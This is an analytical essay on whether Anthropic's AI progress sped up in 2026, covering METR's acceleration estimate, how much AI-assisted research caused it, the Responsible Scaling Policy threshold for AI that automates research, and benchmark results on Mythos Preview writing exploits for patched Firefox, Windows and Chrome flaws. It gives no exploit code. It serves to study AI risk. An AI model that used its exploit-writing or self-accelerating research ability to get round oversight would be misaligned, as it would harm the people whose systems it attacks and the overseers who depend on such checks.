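According to Infobae's Spanish-language news report *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's ratio is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not launched. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three recent ones, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. They finished training in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively.

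If Mythos Preview had been a one-time step, these three models, finished three to six months later, should lie on a line parallel to the old trend line. Zvi rejects the single-step account because the internal scores do not fit it. Peter Wildeford, whom Zvi quotes, made the same point more generally, saying that the acceleration is visible only with the models that outsiders can't use.

The late models' positions relative to the parallel line are better evidence of a lasting acceleration than the ratio of 1.9. As the single-step example showed, one mid-year jump can produce a ratio near 1.6 with no lasting change, and METR's interval extends down to 1.5. A run of later models that keeps pulling away from the parallel line is much harder to explain with one jump.

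The chart could still mislead if it dated released models at their launch and unreleased ones at the end of training. Moving a model three months earlier raises it by almost 4 points relative to a line with a slope of 15 points a year, so the latest progress would look faster than it was. The three unreleased models also cover only a few months, so they are better evidence that progress stayed fast through October than of how long it will stay fast.

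### What could make the estimate wrong

METR's headline applies to "well-specified tasks", which have a clear goal that a grader can check. The AECI consists largely of such tasks. If Anthropic's models improved less at planning research or judging an argument than at these tasks, the index overstates the acceleration in general ability. In the spring, Forecasting AI Futures raised a narrower worry that Anthropic might optimize more for its internal tests than for public ones, which would make the AECI climb faster than an outside index.

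METR also suspects that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. A slow earlier period raises the ratio of current to earlier pace even if the current pace stays the same. With a current pace of 29 points a year, an earlier pace of 15.5 gives a ratio of 1.9, but if a normal earlier pace would have been 18, the ratio falls to 1.6. The ratio depends on both periods, but most of the public argument has been about only the recent one.

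The acceleration could also be underestimated, or it could continue. METR lists signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, which a single slope for the whole year would hide. It adds that the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. Automating more of the research could speed up progress further.

Evidence from outside the tests has the same ambiguity, since an apparent acceleration may be real or may come from a change in what is being counted. Todd combined the revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, and found that it grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025, and at a rate of 8 times a year in the part of 2026 covered by the data. Total growth was bound to speed up as Anthropic became a larger share, because OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold.

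In an invented example, one company has revenue of 90 and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another has revenue of 10 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed. Todd's test was whether Anthropic could keep growing tenfold once it made up most of the combined revenue and could no longer grow by taking customers from OpenAI.

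Outsiders can't check much of METR's report, and this is its most serious limit. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Zvi, the full report ran to about 100 pages. In a response carried by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but argued that publishing what drives the speedup would give other companies a road map. METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgment more than METR would like.

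That judgment deserves some weight because METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, although they give it access to their models, and because its team started out skeptical. With diminishing returns, a company normally has to increase its inputs a good deal just to keep its pace. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. People who expected a small effect and then reported a large one were probably not seeing what they hoped to see. None of this guards against errors in the AECI, which METR took from Anthropic.

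NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's staff were uncertain and disagreed among themselves, although the group as a whole believed that the rate of improvement had doubled. Their disagreement is a reason to give more weight to the range from 1.3 to 3 than to the single figure of 1.9.

Pretraining loss is another measure that may help with part of the problem. It measures how badly a model predicts text during pretraining, the first stage of training. Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's loss curve on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a month after OpenAI published its own. Calculating loss doesn't require choosing a mix of benchmarks, so a bend in the curve can't come from a change in the tests. But loss doesn't reflect what models learn afterward through reinforcement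 learning, so steady progress in loss would not rule out an acceleration in what finished models can do.

### The threshold in Anthropic's safety policy

A doubling of the pace has formal consequences for Anthropic. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a public framework for managing the risks of more capable models, sets a threshold for AI that automates research. Zinner (2026) quotes the threshold in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* and explains that there are two ways to meet it. One is for a model to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. Anthropic wrote in the Mythos 5.2 system card that the model did not seem close to that.

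The other way concerns the pace of progress. Anthropic counts it as a doubling when a single year brings two years' worth of baseline progress. In the terms used here, that is a slope ratio of 2. But a ratio of 2 on a chart is not enough to meet the threshold, for several reasons:

- Anthropic compares the current pace with what it would expect without significant help from AI, and also with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. A fast period in the past therefore raises the bar.
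- It must be plausible that AI's automation of research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. More staff or more computing power would not count.
- Continuing the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

The policy can also apply without a measured ratio of 2. It covers a doubling that Anthropic will "observe or expect", so a forecast can be enough. This makes sense because, if a doubling takes most of a year to distinguish from a one-off jump, a rule that required proof from past scores would take effect long after the faster research had begun. Anthropic warned in its prospectus, the document it filed with regulators before selling shares to the public, that much of the evidence comes from "lagging indicators". On November 2 the company added that it had in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.

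Outsiders can't easily check forecasts, which is a drawback of allowing them. METR had already come close to disagreeing with Anthropic over measurements. In the August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of 2. METR had access to the unredacted version and calculated that its figures implied 1.97. METR thought that the public version understated the acceleration and that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by July 15. Most relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking it had not.

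By November several people thought Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Zvi quotes, reached that conclusion from METR's report and the policy's text. On November 10 Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had written in the Mythos 5.2 system card that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading. Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when.

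Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop training models. The policy commits the company to a set of plans, including:

- recording critical AI development work and using AI to search the records for security threats and for worrying behavior by staff or by AI systems
- ambitious research on security
- systematic tests of whether models behave as intended, including adversarial tests and attempts to examine their internal workings
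- internal testing that finds more ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its public reward program combined
- reports on risk, subject to outside review

Anthropic also sets out stricter measures for the whole industry but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on November 30 that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research aimed at making later models more capable, though safety, alignment and security work would be exempt from the wait. The newsletter objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when training starts, and that the company alone decides which work counts as safety research.

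## What causes a jump: model size, catching up and AI-assisted research

Whether a steep stretch on a capability chart lasts depends on its cause. A company that trained one unusually large model may need a long time to afford a bigger one, while a company whose models have begun to do its research may go faster with each release. In spring 2026, Todd thought that Claude Mythos Preview's lead most likely came from chance, catching up or an unusually large training run. In November, METR judged that AI's help with research probably accounted for most of Anthropic's speedup at the time. Both may be right, since the main cause could have changed in between.

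### A lucky score

Every score has some error, so some models look better than they are. If a model scored above the trend by chance, the next models should fall back to the trend.

Chance can make a model look further ahead than the error of a single score suggests, because people mostly ask about the models that stand out. Suppose six models come out in a few months, all exactly on trend, and each score has a typical error of 1.5 points. On average, the luckiest of the six will score 1.9 points too high. If the trend is 14 points a year, that looks like a lead of 1.6 months, which is about the size of Mythos Preview's estimated lead over the industry.

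Mythos Preview's lead of about 5 points over earlier Claude models is too large to be this kind of luck. The closest publicly available model, Claude Fable 5, also scored 162.5 on the public index in June, slightly above all three estimates for Mythos Preview. If the earlier result had been a fluke, a similar score two months later would have been unlikely.

### A larger model

A larger model has more parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and usually takes more compute (total arithmetic operations) to train. Suppose a company normally multiplies the compute for its best model by five every year, but then makes one of those fivefold increases in two months. It has made a year's increase early, and another would take 25 times the original compute. A jump caused by model size should therefore be a single step, after which models improve at the old rate or more slowly for a while.

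Todd estimated Mythos Preview's size from its price. It cost about five times as much as Opus, which suggests it is about five times as large, because a larger model needs more computing power for every word it writes. But price also depends on demand and on how many chips the company can spare. In June Anthropic sold Fable 5 for two-fifths of the Mythos Preview price, or about twice the price of Opus. If price were proportional to size, Fable 5 would be less than half as large as Mythos Preview. That is possible, but a lower profit margin or a cheaper way of running the model would explain the lower price equally well.

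Outsiders also tried to estimate Mythos Preview's training compute. Forecasting AI Futures quotes Ryan Greenblatt's guess of about 10^27 operations, based on Anthropic's total supply of computing power. The essay points out that this roughly matches Epoch AI's long-run trend for training compute. If the guess is right, Mythos Preview was a normal size for the industry in 2026, though it could still have been a big step for Anthropic.

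In December Kaplan wrote that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Greenblatt's guess is about ten times that limit. Kaplan did not say which models fell under it, so Mythos Preview may be an exception. If it is not, the method outsiders used to make the guess is also in doubt, because a company can use most of its chips for experiments and serving customers instead of for one training run.

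A model trained with little compute is not necessarily small, either. Pretraining takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text. Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10^25 operations, and so does training one with 5 trillion parameters on 3 trillion tokens.

Kaplan attributes recent gains mainly to algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get more out of the same compute, but still considers compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Sam McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, so Anthropic's low training compute figures may not hold for other companies.

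Methods and compute are also hard to separate. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a method that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. The fourfold gain comes from the algorithm but requires the larger run. Davidson guesses that this distorts companies' own estimates of their progress only slightly, because they probably remeasure it every few months.

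The models released after April mostly fit the single step that this explanation predicts, but the unreleased ones do not. METR, which saw Anthropic's compute records, is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration since October 2025. This makes size a poor explanation for the whole year's speedup, but it does not establish how large Mythos Preview was.

### Catching up

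A company that trails its rivals can improve faster than they do for a while, partly because it can copy what already works. Once it catches up, its pace should slow to the industry's.

Anthropic's best model was 4.8 months behind the industry line in August 2025 and, on the lower public estimate, 0.7 months ahead of it in April 2026. It gained 5.5 months in about eight months, so Claude models were improving about 1.7 times as fast as the industry. A temporary catch-up can therefore produce a slope ratio close to the 1.9 that METR later measured.

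Anthropic's summer releases fit this explanation, since they stayed close to the industry trend. METR's suspicion that Anthropic progressed unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025 also fits, because slow progress would have left Anthropic with catching up to do.

Catching up explains the unreleased Claude models less well, because they kept improving quickly after the gap had closed. But OpenAI has unreleased models too, and outsiders can't put both companies' models on one chart, so they can't tell whether Anthropic has pulled ahead or the whole industry has sped up.

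### A new training method

A new training method can raise both the level of capability and the pace of progress, as reinforcement learning did for reasoning models. If a new method causes a speedup, other companies should speed up as they adopt it, and the gains should shrink as the method becomes expensive.

The essay *METR Time Horizons* predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute. If reinforcement learning uses 1% of a company's compute, the company can scale it up tenfold by increasing its total compute by 9%. If it uses half, the same tenfold increase requires 5.5 times the total compute.

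Pretraining loss can help identify this cause. Reinforcement learning doesn't change this loss, so if one model scores much higher than another with the same loss, the gain came from later training. The table gives some of Kaplan's figures for OpenAI models, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. A lower loss is better.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
| --- | --- | --- |
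| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. GPT-4.5 had much better pretraining than o3 but scored 12 points lower because it was not a reasoning model. Anthropic's models followed the same pattern on a smaller scale, with scores rising from 130 to 133 and then 140 across Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet while the loss stayed almost the same.

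Pretraining has since started to improve again. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports that OpenAI's pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then improved greatly from GPT-5.3 onward. The researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's loss curve comes from how the company measured the loss, and OpenAI concedes that it used only a small amount of text. Anthropic's loss chart ends with an unreleased model from November that has a much lower loss than earlier models and a much higher AECI score than Claude Fable 5.2, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Reinforcement learning alone therefore can't explain the latest gains, and progress may continue even if reinforcement learning becomes too expensive to expand quickly.

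Todd also raises the possibility that training has taught models general skills of planning and correcting their own mistakes. If so, a model that can finish tasks of several weeks might soon manage tasks of several months, and time horizons would grow ever faster. A reader of Todd's essay replied that people don't work that way, since a junior programmer who gets good at tasks of several weeks is not automatically as good as a senior one at planning a project that takes years.

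### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI speeds up the research behind the next model, and the next model is better at research, the pace of progress should stay high and may keep rising. The main limit would be whatever AI can't supply, such as chips for testing ideas.

Anthropic rejected this explanation for Mythos Preview. In the April system card, it called the gains it could identify "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". The people involved said in interviews with Anthropic that they had worked without significant help from the weaker models available at the time. Anthropic considered this its most direct evidence but also the hardest to substantiate in public, because the details were sensitive. It shared more details with outside reviewers.

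The dates support Anthropic's account. Its staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview 19 days after the release of Opus 4.6, which means much of the research must have relied on older models. But Anthropic's statement covers only the gains it could identify, and many small time savings would be hard to trace to any one advance.

### What staff surveys can show

Anthropic also asked its staff how much more they got done with AI than without it. In February, the median answer for Opus 4.6 was 2 times. For Mythos Preview, the geometric mean was about 4 times. The Indian Express reported that by October the average for the best unreleased model was around 12 times, double the figure for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

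The Mythos Preview figure came from an informal Slack poll with 130 responses. People chose whether to answer, which probably favored enthusiasts. They picked from a fixed list of speedups, and the question gave 1.25 times as an example, which may have pulled answers down. Anthropic warned against treating quick reactions as reliable figures, especially since many employees now do different kinds of work than they did with weaker models.

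A large speedup on some tasks can produce a much smaller speedup overall. Someone who does half of their work four times as fast and the rest at the usual speed finishes all of it only 1.6 times as fast. Greenblatt's estimate of the true gain from Mythos Preview also happens to be about 1.6 times.

METR had already criticized an earlier Anthropic survey, which the company used in its February risk report to argue that Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based that view on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

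People also judge their own speedup poorly. METR found in trials that AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced programmers down, and Todd notes that programmers greatly overestimated how much the tools helped. Newer models seem to speed programmers up, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), but METR no longer considers its trial method reliable, so there is no good measurement to compare the newer self-reports with.

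Even an accurate survey would measure only how fast people work, and research also needs compute to test ideas. Greenblatt's model of this, as set out by Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, is

software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Four times as much labor with the same compute gives about 2.1 times the software progress (4^0.55). Greenblatt estimated that overall AI progress would be about 1.75 times as fast, which fits if software accounts for about two-thirds of it. Anthropic estimated a much smaller effect, with staff having to work about 40 times as fast to double overall progress. The table applies both views to three estimates of the speedup. The last column assumes a constant exponent, which is about 0.19 based on Anthropic's estimate.

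| How much faster staff work | Overall progress, Greenblatt's model | Overall progress, Anthropic's estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.6 times (Greenblatt, for Mythos Preview) | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 4 times (staff poll, for Mythos Preview) | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 12 times (staff poll, October) | 2.9 times | 1.6 times |

Todd used the first row to argue that AI help was too small to explain Mythos Preview, since the models that helped build it were even weaker. The October poll is consistent with the doubling METR reported, but also with a much smaller or larger speedup.

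### METR's attribution

According to Infobae, METR called the Slack polls very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and one person's gain does not carry over to the whole company. METR also used its interviews with staff and records of headcount, training compute, algorithmic efficiency and spending on AI agents. Staff said AI mostly assists human researchers and rarely makes fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that such contributions would soon matter more.

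From this evidence, METR judged that Anthropic's use of AI probably caused most of the present acceleration, with a rough estimate of 80% and a lot of uncertainty. On that estimate, if the pace has doubled, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI. METR also thought that other causes had played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's share had grown since. This is compatible with Anthropic's April statement, because the research behind Mythos Preview came early in that period.

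Part of METR's case rests on ruling out other causes, and METR notes that its estimate could be too high if it missed or underrated one. The unpublished evidence may be more direct, but outsiders can't judge it. McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but said it was hard to say exactly how much.

Tadepalli argues that METR gave AI too much credit because it ruled out only training compute and not research compute, which companies use to test ideas. If AI doubles what researchers can do, they produce twice as many ideas to test, which gives Anthropic a strong incentive to double its research compute as well. In Greenblatt's model, the extra labor then multiplies software progress by 1.46 and the extra compute multiplies it by 1.37, for a combined factor of 2. That attributes 55% of the gain to labor and 45% to compute. Splitting METR's 80% in the same proportions gives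 44% to AI and 36% to research compute, with the remaining 20% due to other causes.

The argument assumes that extra compute costs the same however much Anthropic adds. If the cost rises steeply, because chips are scarce or have to be diverted from serving customers, the company adds less and AI deserves more of the credit. By Tadepalli's calculation, the cost would have to rise about 2.5-fold with each doubling of compute to restore METR's 80%. The size of Anthropic's research budget is not public, so outsiders can't check how much it grew.

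Both accounts fit the past speedup, but they differ on what could end it. If AI labor caused most of the speedup, better models alone could keep progress fast. If research compute contributed nearly as much, a shortage of chips for research at Anthropic would slow progress.

Anthropic now publishes a measure of how much research AI does, introduced in its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Claude has led 26% of the company's AI research and development since August and has had some part in more than 90% of it, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). In a comment quoted by Zvi, Todd later extrapolated the company's data and expected Claude to lead the research by mid-2027. METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress within the next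 12 months. It has little confidence in that finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

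## A large jump in one field: finding and exploiting software flaws

Claude Mythos Preview was only one or two months ahead of the industry trend in general capability, but Anthropic held it back because of its computer security capabilities. Estimates of its lead in that field range from less than a month to seven months.

An attacker has to find a vulnerability, which is a software flaw they can use, and then write a working exploit, which is a program or input that takes advantage of the flaw. Anthropic claimed a leap in both skills. The public evidence of improvement is strong for writing exploits but mixed for finding vulnerabilities.

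### Two estimates of the lead

*How good is Mythos?* pooled the security tests that had public results in early May. Most came from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models. AISI uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text, and cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model attacks in many steps. The remaining tests were CyberGym and Microsoft's CTI-REALM, which has a model read reports about attacks and write rules for detecting them.

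The essay converted each score p to ln(p/(1 − p)), fitted a straight line to the records set before Mythos Preview, and measured the new model's lead over that line in months. It repeated this many times with resampled data, each time taking the median lead across the tests.

Epoch AI's index of about fifteen security benchmarks, the Cyber-ECI, came out in June and compares new models with the trend since early 2025.

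| Model | *How good is Mythos?*, May | Epoch AI, June |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview | 0.75 months ahead (90th percentile: 2.6) | 7 months ahead (90% interval: 3 to 13) |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.36 months ahead (90th percentile: 4.8) | 3 months ahead (90% interval: 1 to 5) |

The two estimates for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released on April 23, are compatible. The ranges for Mythos Preview don't overlap, so chance probably doesn't explain the difference.

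They also differ on which model was better. In May the two looked tied, with GPT-5.5 perhaps slightly further ahead of trend. By Epoch AI's numbers, the trend line reaches GPT-5.5's level in late July and Mythos Preview's in early November, a gap of about three and a half months of progress between models released 16 days apart.

### Why the estimates differ

Part of the answer is that AISI and Microsoft first tested an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a copy Anthropic had saved before it finished the model. The partners who got access on April 7 received a stronger version.

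AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gives results for an early version of the model. The main cyber range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. The early version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and got through 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 later completed it in 2 of 10 attempts and did better than Mythos Preview on various capture-the-flag tasks, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). These results supported the conclusion that the two models were level, but Anthropic's partners were using a different version of Mythos Preview.

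Later in May, AISI published results for a newer checkpoint, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 in AISI's updated figure for GPT-5.5. The checkpoint was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial systems, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

With only ten attempts each, two equally good models would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time, so the gap between 6 and 3 is weak evidence on its own. The Cooling Tower result strengthens that evidence, since every other model had failed all ten attempts there.

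The second reason is saturation. *How good is Mythos?* relies most on CyberGym, where Mythos Preview was on trend and barely ahead of GPT-5.5 (83.1% against 81.8%). Epoch AI suspects that the test is saturated. About 5% of the software flaws in it have descriptions too vague to identify them. Anthropic also found that frontier models crash the program more than 95% of the time if any flaw counts, so in many of the remaining failures the model triggered a different flaw from the intended one. The instructions don't clearly forbid this.

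Two harder benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, came out in the weeks after the Mythos Preview announcement. Both measure whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working exploit, and even the best models score far below the maximum. Much of Mythos Preview's lead on the Cyber-ECI comes from these two benchmarks, AISI's ranges, and SCONE-bench, a test on smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain).

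The two collections also measure different skills. Epoch AI's mostly covers exploits, while the May collection mixed network attacks, puzzles, reproducing known flaws and defense. Mythos Preview was almost exactly on trend on the defense test, CTI-REALM. Taking the median of such a mix hides a strength that appears on only a few tests. If a model were 0, 0.5, 1, 2 and 9 months ahead on five tests, its median lead would be 1 month and its average lead 2.5 months.

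Epoch AI's estimate also has weak points. It gave Mythos Preview 100% on SCONE-bench because Anthropic said the model had exploited every vulnerability tested. That statement was about an updated version with 12 contracts, while the original benchmark had 405. If the other models' scores come from the original, the index treats two different tests as one.

Some of the software flaws in ExploitGym can't lead to a full exploit, so Epoch AI also had to judge what to count as a perfect score. The benchmark's designers estimated that 60–70% of the flaws could be fully exploited, and Epoch AI chose 65%. Its results hardly change for any ceiling of 50% or more.

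Seven months is the better guess for the lead of the version that partners received, and for writing exploits, though the interval is wide enough to include a lead half as long. The May essay used the public results available at the time, most of which were about a weaker model.

### Turning known flaws into exploits

The best-known result comes from Anthropic's own staff. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on already-fixed flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the test, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits.

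Newer benchmarks show similar gains. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview solved 157 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks within two hours each, while Opus 4.6 solved 15. The totals rise to 226 and 36 if they include exploits that used a different flaw from the intended one. On ExploitBench, which has 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Mythos Preview reached the top level on 21. No other model reached that level with the standard setup, though one did so twice with a company's private tools.

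The most informative comparison separates triggering a flaw from exploiting it. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave several Claude models three attempts at each of a set of flaws that Mozilla and Microsoft had already patched. The table compares Mythos Preview with Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released seven weeks after announcing Mythos Preview.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
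| --- | --- | --- |
| Firefox, 18 flaws: triggered the flaw | 11 | 14 |
| Firefox, 18 flaws: working exploit | 2 | 8 |
| Windows, 21 flaws: triggered the flaw | 15 | 18 |
| Windows, 21 flaws: full exploit | 0 | 8 |

In both programs, Mythos Preview triggered only three more flaws than Opus 4.8, but it was far better at turning flaws into exploits. A benchmark that only tests whether a model can trigger a flaw, as CyberGym does, would therefore show a small gain even if the gain in exploits was large. Mythos Preview was also more reliable. In 50 attempts at each of the 18 Firefox flaws, it triggered 7 of them every time, while Opus 4.8 did so for only one.

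Anthropic ran these tests itself. Outsiders could not repeat the Firefox and Windows tests, but ExploitBench's designers checked Anthropic's results and transcripts for that benchmark. The Firefox and Windows tests also compare only Claude models, which can exaggerate a lead, as it did for general capability. Mythos Preview was also well ahead on ExploitBench and the Cyber-ECI, which include other companies' models.

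Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for these skills, and that they came from general improvements in programming, reasoning and autonomy. If so, the jump in exploits looks like a threshold effect.

### Finding new flaws

Discovery is harder to judge. Epoch AI found no public benchmark for finding flaws in source code that could still distinguish the best models, so it counted the flaws rated high or critical that were recorded at 21 notable organizations. In April 2026 the number was 142% above the 2025 baseline, and in May it was 262% above, or about 3.6 times the baseline. Organizations often record a flaw some time after finding it, so the final counts will probably be higher.

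The rise coincides with both the release of Mythos Preview and a surge in spending. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits to the organizations in Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had its own program, Daybreak. The number of flaws found depends on both the quality and the amount of searching, so a company that searched 3.6 times as much code with an older model might have produced a similar rise. The chart can't show how much each cause contributed, because nobody ran the older models with the same budget on the same code.

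Skeptics argued that older models would also have done well. Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* points out that the company AISLE had reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models. The essay also suggests that Anthropic lacked the resources to offer such an expensive model to everyone and presented the limited access as a virtue.

AISLE's test was easier than the original task, however. Mythos Preview had started from whole projects, while AISLE gave models the relevant piece of code and, in some cases, a hint about the kind of flaw. All eight models recognized one of the two flaws AISLE studied, but only one model fully identified the other. When the code-scanning company Semgrep pointed Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to the right files and simply asked for vulnerabilities, they missed both flaws. Small models can evidently be useful for recognizing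 some flaws once somebody has narrowed the search, but narrowing the search is much of the difficulty.

The skeptics' best example is curl, a tool programmers use to transfer data over the internet. Its code is among the most heavily checked in the world. Mythos Preview reported five flaws in it, but only one was real, and that one was low-severity. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better than earlier tools at finding problems.

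Several AI tools had already searched curl and presumably found the easier flaws. The result therefore suggests that earlier AI was already good at discovery, as Epoch AI argues. It is weaker evidence about code that nobody had searched so thoroughly. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, which is also heavily tested but is much larger than curl and does far more.

A few tests do compare models on the same material:

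- The security company XBOW found that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when the models could read the source code, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.
- Anthropic ran models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source projects and graded the worst crash on a five-step scale. Opus 4.6 produced roughly 250 to 275 crashes on the two lowest steps, and Mythos Preview produced 595. On the highest step, where the model takes full control of the program, the counts were 0 and 10.
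- In the later version of that test that Anthropic reported with Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 caused a crash 61.5% of the time, Mythos Preview 76.7% and Mythos 5 80%.

Both Anthropic tests measure something between discovery and exploitation, since a model has to find a flaw and then trigger it. They suggest that the new model is better at discovery, with about twice as many minor crashes as Opus 4.6, but this gain is much smaller than the jump in exploits.

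Epoch AI thinks the practical gain in finding flaws is mostly fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws matter. A model that can write an exploit can also use it to check that the flaw is real. Contractors reviewed 198 of Anthropic's reports by hand and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating on 89% of them.

Reviewers have to read every report, so false alarms take up their time. If half of a model's reports are wrong, they have to read 200 to confirm 100 flaws, but if only a tenth are wrong, they have to read about 111. The same reviewers could then confirm nearly twice as many flaws in the same time, even if the model were no better at spotting them.

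### How fast security skills are growing

AISI also measures a time horizon for security tasks. It resembles METR's but uses an 80% success rate and limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task. On this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the estimated doubling time fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026. The horizon would grow by a factor of 2.8 in a year at the earlier rate and 5.9 at the later one. Leaving out any one model kept the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

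Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend, and its tasks were too short to show how far above trend the models were. Only six tasks took people eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt. Both models scored so close to the maximum that the results don't show whether the May or June estimate is more accurate.

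The token limit has a large effect on the measured time horizon. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a separate study by Lyptus Research, which used 291 tasks and a 50% success rate. It found that the horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. Raising the budget from two million tokens to ten million increased the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex from 3.1 hours to 10.5. That is 1.8 doublings, or about ten months of progress at the recent pace, without any change to the model, so the budget can make a bigger difference than the whole lead in dispute.

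Comparing models at the same cost would also change the results. GPT-5.5 was four to five times cheaper per token than Mythos Preview, according to *How good is Mythos?*, so a defender with a fixed budget could run it for much longer. Comparisons at equal token counts show which model is more capable, but not which one finds more flaws per dollar.

### After Mythos Preview

Anthropic had expected other companies to take 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar security skills. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that by July, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones, ahead of Mythos 5. Anthropic's lead on that test lasted about three months. But both models nearly completed the range, so the test was close to its ceiling and showed little about their skill at writing exploits.

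Mythos 5 was not a second large jump, and Anthropic described it as only modestly better than Mythos Preview. On CyScenarioBench, the security company Irregular's test of complete attacks, Mythos 5 finished 36.7% of runs, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Opus 4.8.

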